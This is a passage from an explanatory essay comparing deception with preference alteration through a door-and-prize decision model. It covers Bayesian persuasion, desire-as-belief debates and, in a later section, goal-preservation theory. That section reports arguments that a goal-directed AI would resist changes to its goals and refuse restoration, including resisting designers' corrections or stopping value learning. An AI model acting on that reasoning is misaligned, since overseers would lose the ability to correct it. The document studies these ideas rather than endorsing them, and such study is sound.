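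The prosecutor can't do better than this, because evidence that sometimes makes the judge more confident of guilt must at other times make her less confident. Averaged over everything the investigation might find, her probability has to equal the one she began with:

Σ P(message) × P(guilty | message) = P(guilty)

Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this is the only restriction. For any spread of beliefs with the right average, some investigation produces it.

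Now put the adversary at the door under the same rules. It chooses a test of the room and must post the result on the door. Let q be the chance that the result gets the agent inside. When the agent enters, its probability for B is at most 1/3, and when it doesn't, that probability is at most 1. The average has to be 0.8, so

0.8 ≤ q × 1/3 + (1 − q) × 1, that is, q ≤ 0.3

To reach 30%, the test must read "prize" whenever the prize is there (a chance of 0.2), and also one time in eight when B is there (0.8 × 1/8 = 0.1). An agent who reads "prize" gives B a probability of 0.1/0.3 = 1/3 and is indifferent. Like Kamenica and Gentzkow, we assume that an indifferent agent does what the sender wants. A perfectly accurate test would get the agent in only 20% of the time.

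An adversary who raises the utility of B to 1.25 gets the agent to enter every time. The adversary can also combine the two methods, since an agent with a weaker aversion to B will tolerate a higher probability of it. Honest evidence gets the agent to enter 40% of the time if the adversary first raises the utility of B to −5, and 60% of the time at −2.5. At −1.25, the agent enters without any evidence.

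Some of this contrast comes from the adversary's method and has little to do with the difference between beliefs and wants. The rule about averages limits only what an adversary can do with evidence. An adversary that could write a probability of 0.2 directly into the agent's memory would also succeed every time, though it still couldn't make entering worth more than 5, the value of the prize. An adversary that alters preferences also needs some access to the agent's wants, such as a drug or a training process, and the model assumes it has this access.

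### What lying adds

The forged note also got the agent in every time, but it did so by acting as evidence. The agent expected to find a note about the prize one time in five (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.2). Finding one would lower its probability for B to 0.2, and finding none would raise it to 0.95. Weighted by how likely the agent thinks each outcome is, these average to 0.8, its starting probability, as they should. But the adversary leaves the reassuring note every time, which is more often than the agent expects, so the agent's probability always falls to 0.2 instead of averaging 0.8.

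*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) studies a case where the agent, called the receiver, knows how often the adversary, called the sender, can lie. The sender announces an official test. With probability χ the receiver gets the honest result, and otherwise the sender picks the message. The receiver knows χ but can't tell which kind of message has arrived. The model becomes Bayesian persuasion when χ is 1 and *cheap talk* when χ is 0.

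At the door, an adversary who can choose the message will always choose "prize". The agent goes in only if "prize" appears at most one time in eight when B is there, so the adversary can succeed only if it chooses the message at most one time in eight, which means χ must be at least 7/8. At or above that threshold, it can still get the agent in 30% of the time by making the official test more accurate to compensate for the lies. Just below it, even a perfectly accurate official test is not enough, and the success rate drops from 30% to zero. Lipnowski and colleagues prove that whenever a sender can benefit from persuasion at all, its influence drops abruptly like this at some starting belief and some level of credibility.

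Distrust can even help the receiver. In one of their examples, a government wants a firm to invest and commissions a report from the central bank. The firm earns more on average when it knows that the government tampers with a third of the reports than when the bank is fully independent, because a government known to tamper has to commission a more revealing report to be believed.

Sobel (2019) points out in *Lying and Deception in Games* that nobody can deceive an agent that ignores all messages. He defines a lie as a statement the speaker believes to be false, and deception as leaving the audience with beliefs further from the truth than some other available message would have. A true but selective message can therefore deceive, and a lie does not deceive if everyone sees through it.

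A sender's incentives can give an agent reason to trust it, whatever its character. *Credible Persuasion* (Lin and Liu, 2024) calls a disclosure policy credible if the sender can't profit by tampering with messages while keeping their overall frequencies the same. Suppose the agent can count how often the sender reports "prize" across many doors. An adversary who wants the agent to enter every room, whatever it contains, gains nothing by moving "prize" reports from one door to another. Every policy this adversary might use therefore passes the test, so passing is a rather weak guarantee of honesty. In *Persuasion for the long run*, a sender is credible only because it wants to maintain a public record of accuracy, which can be enough with the right kind of record. An adversary who alters the agent's preferences directly doesn't need the agent to believe anything it says.

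### How far the change spreads

Suppose there is a second door next to the first, and the agent expects B behind the second door with probability 0.6 and the prize with probability 0.4. The forged note is only about the first door. The table shows the value of each option to the agent before any interference, after the note, and after each of two preference changes (a reversal and a weakened aversion).

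| | Before | Forged note | B raised to 1.25 | B raised to −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First door | −7 | 2 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Second door | −4 | −4 | 2.75 | 1.4 |
| B for certain | −10 | −10 | 1.25 | −1 |

The deceived agent goes through the first door but still refuses the second. Both altered agents go through both doors, and the one whose preference has reversed will also take B when there is no chance of a prize. The reversed preference applies to every other route to B too, so an agent that would once have paid to escape B will now pay a little to keep it.

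How far a change in behaviour spreads depends on how general the altered belief or preference is. If the agent avoids B only because it believes that B causes pain, its dislike of B is derived from that belief, and a single lie, that B is painless, changes its behaviour at every door. A preference change can also be local. The formal model allows an adversary to raise the utility of "B behind the first door" and leave "B anywhere else" at −10, though that would be a very odd preference. Because preferences are usually general and facts about rooms are usually local, an observer can use the spread of a change as evidence of which kind was altered, but not as proof.

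### What the truth does

If someone now opens the first door far enough for the agent to see B, the deceived agent values entering at −10 and turns back. The agent with the reversed preference values it at 1.25 and goes in. The agent with the weakened aversion values it at −1 and also turns back, although nobody has restored its old preference. Learning what is in the room therefore undoes the effect of deception but does not restore a changed preference, even when it stops the agent from entering.

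Learning what the adversary did affects each agent differently. An agent that discovers the forgery returns to a probability of 0.8 and stays out. An agent that learns its utilities were altered gains no new reason to stay out, unless it treats the tampering as evidence about what is in the room or wants its old preferences back. An agent persuaded by the honest test learns nothing, because it knew from the start that the adversary designed the test to get it inside. It still gives B a probability of one third and goes in.

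### Mistakes by the agent's own standards

Over many such doors, the agent that trusts the forged note meets B four times in five and averages −7 by its unchanged utilities. Bonnet, Leturc and colleagues (2021), in *Influencing Choices by Changing Beliefs*, describe deceivers as agents that give false information or otherwise lead others into actions they will regret. In their example, a man with back pain buys a drug after a bot tells him it isn't addictive, knowing that it is. He wants relief without addiction both when he buys the drug and afterwards, so the purchase goes against his own preferences.

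The agent whose preference the adversary reversed is right about the odds and gets what it now wants. Going in is worth 2 by its new utilities and −7 by its old ones, and nothing in the model determines which utilities should count.

Honest persuasion complicates the comparison because an adversary who selects evidence is manipulating information, yet the agent that reads the honest test has accurate beliefs and makes no mistake. When the agent enters, it meets B one time in three and finds the prize the other two times, so it averages 0, the same as if it stayed out. The judge also does no worse, since she reaches the right verdict 70% of the time with or without the prosecutor's investigation. But the agent loses the better information it might have had. A perfectly accurate test would have been worth 0.2 × 5 = 1 to it.

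### Letters, frames, threats and bribes

In Strohmaier and Messerli's example, a letter with news of a death puts an outgoing person off company. This is best classed as a mixed case, in which a change of belief causes a preference alteration. Suppose an adversary sent the letter for that purpose. The rule about averages limits how the news can change the person's beliefs, but not how far grief can change their tastes. The change affects how they feel about every party, and nobody can correct it with the truth, because the news is true. If the letter is a forgery, the person's beliefs should recover once they find out, but their liking for company may not. Philosophers who doubt that there are fundamental preferences could instead say that the person has learned something about what company is worth, so the whole change is derived.

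Framing is harder to place. "You have a one-in-five chance of the prize" and "you have a four-in-five chance of B" give the agent the same information, and an expected-utility maximiser responds to both in the same way. A real agent might go in after hearing the first and stay out after hearing the second. One explanation is that the first description draws its attention away from B, so that B gets only a fraction w of its usual weight. The agent then enters if

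0.8 × w × (−10) + 0.2 × 5 > 0, that is, w < 1/8

Cutting the weight of B to one eighth has the same effect as raising its utility to −1.25, so an observer who sees a single choice could record the change as a weakened aversion to B. If the agent stays out again as soon as someone reminds it of B, the frame has changed its planner, but if B still matters less when the agent has both descriptions in mind, the frame has changed its preferences. In the reason-based theory of Franz Dietrich and Christian List, however, preferences depend on which features of the options motivate the agent, so a shift in what motivates it is already a change of preference.

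Threats and bribes belong in a third category, because they change the agent's circumstances. If the adversary pays the agent 8 units to go in, entering is worth −7 + 8 = 1. If it threatens to do 8 units of damage if the agent stays out, staying out is worth −8, which is worse than the −7 for entering. In both cases, the agent's utilities for fully described outcomes stay the same, and its new beliefs about what will follow are true. Bonnet and colleagues have a related category, *regimentation*, for influence that adds or removes options. For example, when the wife of the man with back pain hides his pills, he stops taking them, although his wants and his beliefs about the drug haven't changed.

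Unlike honest evidence, a big enough bribe works every time, but the adversary has to pay it. A bluff requires no payment and is information manipulation, since the agent comes to believe in a punishment that will never happen. A sincere threat also works through beliefs and has no effect unless the agent hears it. But the resulting belief is accurate, because the adversary has made it so. A careless modeller may also confuse a threat with a preference alteration. If the model contains only the outcomes "inside" and "outside", the threat will look like a drop in the utility of "outside", when "outside with damage" is a different outcome.

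### Preferences that follow from new beliefs

In *From Belief Change to Preference Change*, Lang and van der Torre use the example of someone who wants to eat sushi, learns that the fish is old, and no longer wants to. They represent this person with two rankings of the possible situations, one by how plausible they are and one by how much the person likes them. The person likes eating fresh sushi more than not eating, and not eating more than eating stale sushi. They prefer eating to not eating if they like the most plausible way of eating more than the most plausible way of not eating. The news makes eating stale sushi more plausible than eating fresh sushi, which reverses the preference for eating without changing how much the person likes each situation.

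Only a derived preference has changed, so if an adversary invented the story about the old fish, it is information manipulation.

As with the lemonade and the weather forecast, though, the answer depends on how finely the model describes the situations. Lang and van der Torre point out that if the model leaves out whether the fish is fresh, the lie looks like a preference alteration. They also discuss a lottery winner who starts to care more about a flat's quality than its price. They say this could be a change in the world or in her tastes, depending on whether the model treats her as part of the world. The first description seems better if she always wanted a good flat and can now afford one.

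Lang and van der Torre think that information and events mostly change preferences by changing beliefs first. Commands and suggestions may be an exception. In some logical models, an order from an authority makes the agent prefer situations in which it has carried out the order, without involving its beliefs. If the order changes the agent's preference ranking itself, the adversary has altered a preference with words alone. If the agent obeys only because it fears punishment or wants to please, the new preference is derived.

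They also prove that "preference change implies surprise". Under certain assumptions about how an agent revises its beliefs, news it already considered normal can't change its derived preferences. So if they do change after such news, either those assumptions fail or something has changed the agent's underlying ranking. The principle doesn't hold when beliefs are probabilities, because an agent that gives B a probability just above one third can change its preferences after hearing something it thought quite likely.

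### Are desires beliefs about value?

All these classifications assume that wanting something and believing something are different states. *Desire as belief* (Lewis 1999, first published in 1988) defends this assumption, which philosophers associate with David Hume. On Hume's view, only desire moves us, and beliefs just tell us how to get what we want. Lewis considers a challenge from an academic hiring decision. You would love to have the friendly Neiss as a colleague, but you vote for the disagreeable Meane, who is slightly better at philosophy, because you believe that hiring Meane would be good. A belief seems to have moved you against your desires. Lewis replies that desires can be "warm" or "cold", and that your wish to hire the best candidate is a cold one.

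*Supposition and Choice* follows Jeffrey in calling a change in an option's expected value *doxastic* if it comes from a change in beliefs and *valuational* if it comes from a change in the underlying values. If wanting B is the same as believing that B is good, every valuational change is also doxastic, so the adversary at the door who raised the utility of B has given the agent a new belief about value.

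Lewis tried to refute a precise version of this idea. As Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, explain, it says that a rational agent desires a proposition A exactly as much as it believes that A is good. With desirability on a scale from 0 to 1,

Des(A) = P(A is good)

This has to stay true whatever the agent learns. Suppose it learns that A is true. Its probability that A is good becomes P(A is good | A), and the desirability of A must match it. Lewis assumes that learning A doesn't change how desirable A is. It follows that

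P(A is good) = P(A is good | A)

Ordinary learning can break this equation. Suppose "A is true" and "A is good" are independent and each have probability 1/2. The four combinations then have probability 1/4 each, and both sides of the equation equal 1/2. The agent then learns that at least one of the two statements holds. This rules out the combination where both are false and leaves the other three with probability 1/3 each. The left side rises to 2/3, while the right side stays at 1/2. So an agent can't both learn rationally and keep its desires tied to its beliefs in this way.

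Critics have attacked the assumption that learning A doesn't change A's desirability. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) shows that this assumption contradicts the theory Lewis was using. Something the agent is sure of is no longer news, so as the probability of A approaches 1, its desirability on Jeffrey's scale approaches that of the tautology. The paper still rejects the simple thesis, on other grounds, for any view on which things are either good or not good, with nothing in between.

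Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, thinks both sides should still accept that a rational person desires things in proportion to their *expected* goodness. Suppose the agent at the door becomes three-quarters sure that B has a goodness of 5, and leaves a one-quarter probability that it is −10. The expected goodness of B is then 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × (−10) = 1.25, the same utility that the second adversary gave it. We therefore can't tell from the utility alone whether the adversary changed a brute liking or the agent's beliefs about how good B is.

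Whether the altered agent is mistaken depends on what "good" means. If goodness is an objective fact and B really is bad, the agent has a false belief, and its adversary is a kind of deceiver. Hájek and Pettit defend another view, on which the content of "A is good" depends partly on the agent's own state of mind. An adversary who changes what the agent cares about may then also change what "B is good" means for it, and so make the new belief true. This view also blocks Lewis's argument, which works only if the content stays fixed while the agent's beliefs change. Lewis knew of this loophole and thought it too easy to count as a victory for his opponents.

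Philosophers still disagree about whether desires are beliefs. Gregory (2022) argues that they are beliefs about what we have reason to do, which he thinks explains why it is rational to act on them. McCormack (2023), in *Desire-as-belief and evidence sensitivity*, replies that Gregory overestimates how much desires respond to evidence, and that it is better to think of desiring something as more like having it *appear* valuable. An appearance can persist even when we believe it is misleading, as optical illusions do, so an adversary who changed how B appears to the agent might leave the agent attracted to something it sincerely believes to be bad. According to Gregory's (2026) review of *The Epistemology of Desire and the Problem of Nihilism*, its author, Allan Hazlett, holds that desires can be accurate or inaccurate. If so, a new desire could be mistaken even if the agent is right about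 everything in the room.

Even without settling whether the new want is a belief about value or a fundamental preference, an observer can ask what would change the agent's mind. If evidence about B would make the agent dislike it again, it makes sense to treat the want as a belief about value. If no evidence would, the want functions as a fundamental preference, whatever we call it. The agent will pursue B by any route, and will still want it after finding out what is behind the door.

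## Would the agent resist the change, or try to undo it?

An agent that foresees a change to its preferences can judge the change by what it would do afterwards. In a well-known thought experiment, someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses because he doesn't want anyone to be murdered and knows that he would murder people after taking it. Caring about the victims and understanding what the pill does are enough to make him refuse, even if he has no attachment to his own character.

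In "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), Stephen Omohundro argued that any sufficiently intelligent system will tend to protect its goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if its future self still pursues them. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) calls this tendency *goal-content integrity* and limits it to final goals, which are close to what we have called fundamental preferences. Agents revise their subgoals all the time as they learn, so the argument gives them no reason to defend a derived preference against good evidence.

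Bostrom expects a wide range of agents to have a reason to resist changes to their final goals, whatever those goals are. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow used decision theory to examine this claim and found that even an agent with randomly selected desires is biased towards preserving them. This bias allows for exceptions, and some kinds of agent are designed to be exceptions.

### Three agents and a pill

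In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues turned Omohundro's argument into theorems. In their model, every action includes both something the agent does in the world and a choice of any utility function for the next step. This exaggerates what real agents can do, but an agent that refuses to change itself with this much freedom will also refuse with less.

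Each utility function scores the agent's history so far between 0 and 1, and a factor γ, also between 0 and 1, makes later scores count for less. Write h₁, h₂ and so on for the histories after one step, two steps and so on. A *hedonistic* agent scores each future moment by the utility function it will have by then, and maximises the expected value of

uₜ₊₁(h₁) + γ uₜ₊₂(h₂) + γ² uₜ₊₃(h₃) + …

The other two kinds of agent score the whole future by the utility function they have now:

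uₜ(h₁) + γ uₜ(h₂) + γ² uₜ(h₃) + …

An *ignorant* agent assumes that it will keep following its present policy even if its utility function changes, while a *realistic* agent knows that a new utility function will lead it to act differently.

Suppose each of them stands at the door and can take a pill that raises the utility of B from −10 to 1.25.

| Agent | Utility of B it uses to judge the result | What it expects to do after the pill | Value of taking the pill | Value of refusing | Choice |
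|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 1.25 | enter | 2 | 0 | takes it |
| Ignorant | −10 | stay out | 0 | 0 | either |
| Realistic | −10 | enter | −7 | 0 | refuses |

Everitt and colleagues prove a general version of each row. For a hedonistic agent, it is always optimal to adopt a utility function that gives every history the top score of 1. The total is then 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible. In their example, a chess program rewarded for winning finds a bug that lets it type in a new utility function. The program sets the function to 1 for everything and no longer needs to play well.

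An ignorant agent assigns exactly the same value to two plans that differ only in the utility function it adopts, because its calculation doesn't include that function. So it may damage itself by accident.

By the theorem about realistic agents, if an agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also be optimal by its *original* utility function, at least in the situations it actually reaches. A successor that would act badly after some possible observation has a lower expected value than the present policy, so the agent never chooses it. The agent may still make harmless changes, such as ones that speed up its computations. The theorem covers every optimal policy, whereas Bill Hibbard had earlier proved that some optimal policy doesn't modify itself, which is true of ignorant agents too.

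Only the realistic agent therefore behaves like Gandhi, and to do so it must both foresee the pill's effects and judge them by its present utilities. An agent without foresight has no objection to the pill, and one that uses its future utilities can welcome it. The hedonistic agent is also strange, because it compares numbers from two different utility functions. Adding 12 to every utility in the new function changes no preference, but it makes the pill look 12 units better to this agent. The agent tries to accumulate utility, much as a standard reinforcement-learning agent tries to accumulate reward.

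### When someone else makes the change

Everitt and colleagues deliberately excluded changes made by anyone other than the agent. When an adversary makes the change, the agent doesn't choose its next utility function. It can only choose protective measures, such as using a lock, posting a guard or avoiding strangers who might give it a pill that changes its preferences.

Suppose a realistic agent knows that the adversary will raise B to 1.25 unless the agent buys a lock. Without the lock, the agent will go in, which is worth −7 by its present utilities. With the lock, it will stay out, which is worth 0. It would therefore give up to 7 units of utility to prevent the change.

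That figure holds when the agent is certain of the attack and the lock always works. If the agent thinks there is a probability r of an attack and the lock stops a fraction s of attacks, the most it will give up for the lock is 7 × r × s. With a one-in-ten chance of an attack and a lock that works half the time, this is 0.35. An agent that has never thought of the possibility will give up nothing, however much it cares about B, so its failure to protect itself doesn't show that it was indifferent to the change.

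The agent can also protect the outcome instead of its preferences. If it welds the door shut, the adversary can still make it like B but can't get it to go inside. At the present odds it would have stayed out anyway, so it loses only the effort of welding. It would lose more if it might later have learned for certain what was in the room, because a perfectly accurate test was worth 1 unit to it. Any other doors also remain unprotected.

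An adversary can weaken the agent's resistance by making the change gradually. Suppose it raises the utility of B in small steps, and the agent looks only one step ahead. The early steps don't affect what the agent does, so the agent sees no reason to give up any utility to stop them. When the utility of B reaches −1.3, entering is worth 0.8 × (−1.3) + 0.2 × 5 = −0.04. The next step, to −1.2, will make the agent go through the door, but the agent would now give up only 0.04 to prevent that step. An agent that foresaw the whole series would have given up as much as 7 at the start to prevent it.

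The argument for goal preservation applies to bad goals as well as good ones, so an agent may resist well-meaning outsiders too. Everitt and colleagues point out that if designers give a realistic agent the wrong utility function, it will resist their attempts to correct it. If they planned for it to learn better values over time, it would want to modify itself to stop learning them.

### After the change

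Once the adversary has succeeded, the agent judges the future by its new utility function. Suppose a friend offers to restore its old preference. If the agent refuses, it will go in, which is worth 2 by its new utilities. If it accepts, it will stay out, which is worth 0. It would therefore give up as much as 2 units to avoid being changed back, for the same reason it would have protected its old preference before the change. Similarly, if someone slipped Gandhi the pill that makes him want to kill people, he would refuse the antidote because he would expect it to lead to fewer murders.

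An agent misled by the forged note has no comparable reason to avoid the truth and might even pay for it.

The two prices depend on different things, as we can see by varying how far the adversary raises the utility of B.

| Utility of B after the change | Value of entering to the altered agent | Most the original agent would give up to prevent the change | Most the altered agent would give up to avoid restoration |
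|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | −3 (stays out) | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.2 | 7 | 0.2 |
| 1.25 | 2 | 7 | 2 |
| 10 | 9 | 7 | 9 |

The original agent cares only about what it will end up doing, so weakening its aversion enough that it goes through the door is as bad, from its point of view, as reversing the aversion completely. The altered agent cares about how much it now gains by going in. If its aversion was only weakened, that gain is small, so it hardly minds being restored and will agree to it if offered a little more than 0.2 units.

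The smallest alteration is therefore also the easiest to reverse, so an adversary who expects a rescue attempt has a reason to make a larger one. Suppose the original agent sees the attack coming, can't stop it, and is willing to pay a friend up to 7 to restore it before it reaches the door. If the adversary has raised B to 1.25, the altered agent will offer the friend at most 2 to go away, and a friend who works for the highest bidder will carry out the repair. If the adversary has raised B to 10, the altered agent can offer 9 and win. The two bids are comparable only if the agent pays in something it values equally before and after the change.

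An altered agent may still want its old preference back if it has preferences about its preferences. Bostrom mentions agents whose final goals include having certain values, such as compassion. An adversary who rewrites only the utility of B leaves such a goal intact. Suppose the agent assigns a value of −3 to being the kind of agent that pursues B. Before the change, it would have given up as many as 10 units to prevent it. Afterwards, staying as it is and going in is worth 2 − 3 = −1, and being restored is worth 0, so it would give up as much as 1 unit to be restored. A heroin user who wants the drug and also pays for treatment may be in this position. Which of the two preferences other people should respect is a separate question.

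### Agents that would accept the change

Bostrom lists other reasons for an agent to change its own final goals. One is to earn trust, since an agent whose goals are visible to others may get better deals if it really comes to want to keep its promises. Suppose a partner at the door pays 8 units to any agent that can show it likes B. Becoming such an agent and going in is worth −7 + 8 = 1, so even a realistic agent would agree to the change. Another reason is storage. If an agent almost never meets B, keeping a preference about it may use more storage than the preference is worth.

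Bostrom also observes that people often seem happy to let their final goals drift, perhaps because they don't know exactly what those goals are. For example, someone deciding to have a child may predict that they will come to love the child for its own sake, even if they don't care much about children yet.

Uncertainty about one's own values ought to make an agent more willing to change them. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, shows that this can go wrong. His agent gives equal probability to two views of what is valuable: cakes, or deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask its programmer which view is correct. If it asks, it expects to end up baking one cake or causing three deaths, with equal probability. An agent that scores both results by its present half-and-half values gets

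0.5 × (0.5 × 1) + 0.5 × (0.5 × 3) = 1

If the agent doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, which it scores at 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. It chooses not to ask because it mistakenly judges its better-informed future self by its present uncertainty. If it scored each result by the values it would know to be correct after asking, asking would be worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.

A realistic agent is right to use its current utilities to judge Gandhi's pill, because the pill gives it no information about what is valuable. But an agent that is trying to find out what is valuable can't learn if it judges changes to its utilities in the same way.

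Armstrong also proposes an *indifferent* agent, which maximises one utility function before a change and another afterwards, and gains nothing by blocking or encouraging the change. In the door example, its designers could achieve this by crediting the agent with 7 units whenever the change goes through, which cancels the loss it foresees. Such an agent would not give up any units for a lock. Armstrong intends the indifference to cover only changes that the agent's designers have approved, so an adversary would have to deceive the agent about whether its change was approved, even though the change itself would be a preference alteration.

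### Is it irrational to give up a goal?

All of this assumes that a rational agent with a goal must count the loss of that goal as a setback. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) reject this assumption in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. They start from instrumental rationality, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes as adopting suitable means to one's ends. It doesn't require anyone to have particular ends. They argue that abandoning a goal is never instrumentally irrational, because an agent that does so never fails to take a required means to a goal it *has*.

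Suppose Marian's goal is to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button. She doesn't press it. She paints on the first day, as her goal requires, and stops on the second, when she no longer has the goal. She never seems to neglect a goal while she has it.

A natural reply, which Southan and colleagues call the "delay objection", is that Marian makes her mistake on the first day, when she doesn't press the button. She still wants a blue wall, and she knows she won't get one unless she presses it. Southan and colleagues agree that it is normally irrational to make sure you will later lack the means to your end, but they make an exception when the means you will lack is the goal itself. They say that nobody can fail at a goal by abandoning it while they still have it, and that the failure comes later, when nobody has the goal any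 more.

This answer seems to confuse failing to reach a goal with failing to take the means to it. Suppose Marian keeps her goal but throws away her only brush on the first evening. The wall stays unfinished on the second day, but she acted irrationally on the first. Leaving the button alone has the same foreseeable result for the wall, and she still wants the wall to be blue when she does it, so it is hard to see why that choice should be excused.

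Expected utility theory supports the reply. When the agent at the door takes the pill, it chooses an option worth −7 over one worth 0, by the utilities it has at that moment. The timing objection fails for an agent that is purely fixated on maximising its utility function and intelligent enough to predict when an action will alter that function. According to *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, such an agent will never choose that action.

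The objection is stronger against the broader claim that *every* rational agent will protect its goals, because some goals don't extend to times when the agent no longer has them. Someone who hates olives might happily take a pill that made her enjoy them, because she only objects to eating olives while she dislikes them. Gandhi, by contrast, objects to the murders however he would feel about them at the time. If the agent's aversion to B is like the aversion to olives, meeting B while liking it might be worth 0 by its original utilities. Taking the pill and going in would then be worth 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 5 = 1, and the agent should take the pill.

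Whether an agent resists therefore depends on exactly what it wants, and Southan and colleagues are right that instrumental rationality doesn't settle that. They also accept that keeping a goal usually helps an agent achieve it, and they don't predict that agents will drop their goals. If their argument fully succeeded, it would also apply after the change, so an altered agent could accept restoration without being irrational.

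### What the agent can learn from its own past

An altered agent may remember that it used to avoid B. Everitt and colleagues assume that neither beliefs nor utilities depend on the record of past modifications, so this memory can't matter in their model. A more realistic agent could wonder why its behaviour has changed.

If the agent remembers that it avoided B out of dislike, and it has learned nothing new about B since, it can work out that its wants have changed. If the new want is a fundamental preference, that change alone gives the agent no reason to stay out of B.

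The memory is more useful if the agent treats its wants as beliefs about how good B is. It then has two verdicts to combine, its old one of −10 and its new one of 1.25. If it gives the old verdict a weight of w, it values B at

−10w + 1.25(1 − w) = 1.25 − 11.25w

At the original odds, the agent goes in only if this value is above −1.25, which requires w to be below 2/9. So even a fairly modest weight on its former judgement is enough to keep it outside.

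How much weight the agent should give its old verdict depends on how the new one came about. Armstrong requires that an agent that learns its values can't expect, on average, to move them in any particular direction. This is the rule about averages from Bayesian persuasion, applied to values. An adversary who would have made the agent like B whatever B was like breaks the rule. The new verdict is then no evidence of B's value, and an agent that finds this out should go back to −10.

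The discovery can also tell the agent something about the room. Suppose it thinks that an adversary would go to the trouble of altering it with probability 0.9 if B is there, and 0.3 if the prize is there. Once it has worked out that someone altered it, its probability for B rises from 0.8 to

(0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 0.92

If the adversary raised B to −1, entering is now worth about −0.54 and the agent turns back. If the adversary raised B to 1.25, entering is still worth about 1.54 and the agent goes in. Suspicion can therefore save an agent whose aversion has only been weakened, but not one whose preference has been reversed, because that agent likes everything it might find in the room.

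An agent that remembers only its behaviour is worse off. It knows that it used to avoid B, but not whether it disliked B or believed something about B that it has since forgotten. An adversary could give it a false explanation, for example that it avoided B only because of a rumour that turned out to be untrue. The agent would then mistake its changed preference for a corrected belief. To check the explanation, it would have to infer its old beliefs and desires from its past choices, which are usually all that an outside observer has.

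## Can behaviour alone reveal which of the two happened?

Choices depend on probabilities multiplied by values, so an observer who sees only choices can't see either factor separately. The online essay *Utility functions and probabilities are entangled* illustrates this with two people who fund research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. April has come to think that the research has a 10% chance of working and that success would be as good as saving 10 billion lives. Autumn, who has accepted some moral arguments about the long-term future, gives it a 0.001% chance and values success at 100 trillion lives. Both expect the research to save the equivalent of 1 billion lives, so they make the same funding decisions. Those decisions don't reveal that April changed her mind about the odds while Autumn changed her mind about what matters.

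### The same products from different factors

At the door, before anyone interferes, B contributes 0.8 × (−10) = −8 to the value of entering, and the prize contributes 0.2 × 5 = 1. Another agent could give B a probability of 0.2 and a utility of −40, and the prize a probability of 0.8 and a utility of 1.25:

0.2 × (−40) + 0.8 × 1.25 = −8 + 1 = −7

The first agent expects B and dislikes it. The second thinks B unlikely but dreads it, and doesn't care much for the prize. Both stay out. (The 1.25 here is the utility of the prize and has nothing to do with the 1.25 to which the adversary raised B.)

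A lottery with known chances can tell the two agents apart only if we assume that an outcome has the same utility whatever is behind the door. The first agent is indifferent between staying out and a lottery that gives B with a 1-in-3 chance and the prize otherwise. Under that assumption, the second should tolerate only about a 1-in-33 chance of B. But suppose instead that the second agent cares four times as much as the first about everything that happens while B is in the room, and a quarter as much about everything that happens while the prize is there. It then ranks every lottery and every bet exactly as the first does.

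Tsakas (2021), in *Identification of misreported beliefs*, gives the general recipe. Take any probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, and in each state multiply the agent's utilities by

old probability of the state / new probability of the state

The expected utility of every act stays the same, so even a complete record of the agent's preferences among acts doesn't determine its beliefs. Savage obtained unique beliefs only by assuming that utilities don't depend on the state. Choices can show whether *some* state-independent utility function fits the agent, but according to Tsakas they can't show that this function is the agent's actual one.

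The second agent values a dollar sixteen times as much when B is behind the door as when the prize is, and without some explanation we might reasonably refuse to believe that such an agent exists. An explanation is easier to find when people have a stake in the event. Democrats and Republicans, for example, regularly report very different probabilities for political events such as the winner of the next election. They may really disagree, or each side may be exaggerating. Tsakas points out that paying them for accuracy doesn't show which, because choosing a report is choosing a bet, and someone may enjoy winning a bet more when their party has won too.

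If the observer knew how the value of a dollar to an agent varied between states, they could work out the agent's beliefs from its bets. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) describes this as a duality between identifying beliefs and identifying relative marginal utilities, meaning how much a little extra is worth in one state compared with another. Both agents at the door bet on B at odds of 4 to 1. If the observer knew that the second agent valued a dollar sixteen times as much when B was there, they could divide those odds by sixteen to get 1 to 4, which gives the agent's probability of 0.2.

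### A ranking that survives

The multipliers are ratios of probabilities, so they are always positive, and multiplying −10 by a positive number can't produce a number above 0. Rescaling therefore leaves B on the same side of the baseline in the state where B is behind the door.

An observer can use this by offering the agent a contract under which a guide first looks behind the door. The agent must go in if B is there and stay out if the prize is there. The contract differs from staying out only when B is there, so its value is the probability of B times the utility of B.

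| | Probability of B | Utility of B | Value of the contract | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.8 | −10 | −8 | refuses |
| Before, rescaled | 0.2 | −40 | −8 | refuses |
| Forged note | 0.2 | −10 | −2 | refuses |
| B raised to −1 | 0.8 | −1 | −0.8 | refuses |
| B raised to 1.25 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 1 | accepts |

If an agent used to refuse this contract and now accepts it, it has come to rank B above staying out, whatever it believes about the room. This holds as long as the agent trusts the guide, gives B some probability and still maximises expected utility. This test can't reveal a weaker aversion to B, because an agent that still ranks B below staying out refuses the contract, just as a deceived agent does.

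The inference also depends on describing B completely. If the agent avoided B only because it thought B was painful, it would also accept the contract after being falsely told that B is painless. In that case "B" covered two outcomes, B with pain and B without, and the observer should have offered a separate contract for each. Knowing when to stop dividing outcomes is hard, because the agent may have beliefs about B that the observer has never thought of.

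### Mixing probability with desirability

In Jeffrey's framework, the ambiguity takes another form. Suppose the agent thinks that somebody will probably push it through the door, and gives a probability of 5/7 to going in. If it does go in, it expects B with probability 0.8, as before. Here are two descriptions of its attitudes:

| | Probability (first) | Desirability (first) | Probability (second) | Desirability (second) |
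|---|---|---|---|---|
| I go in and find B | 4/7 | −10 | 2/7 | −40 |
| I go in and find the prize | 1/7 | 5 | 2/7 | 5 |
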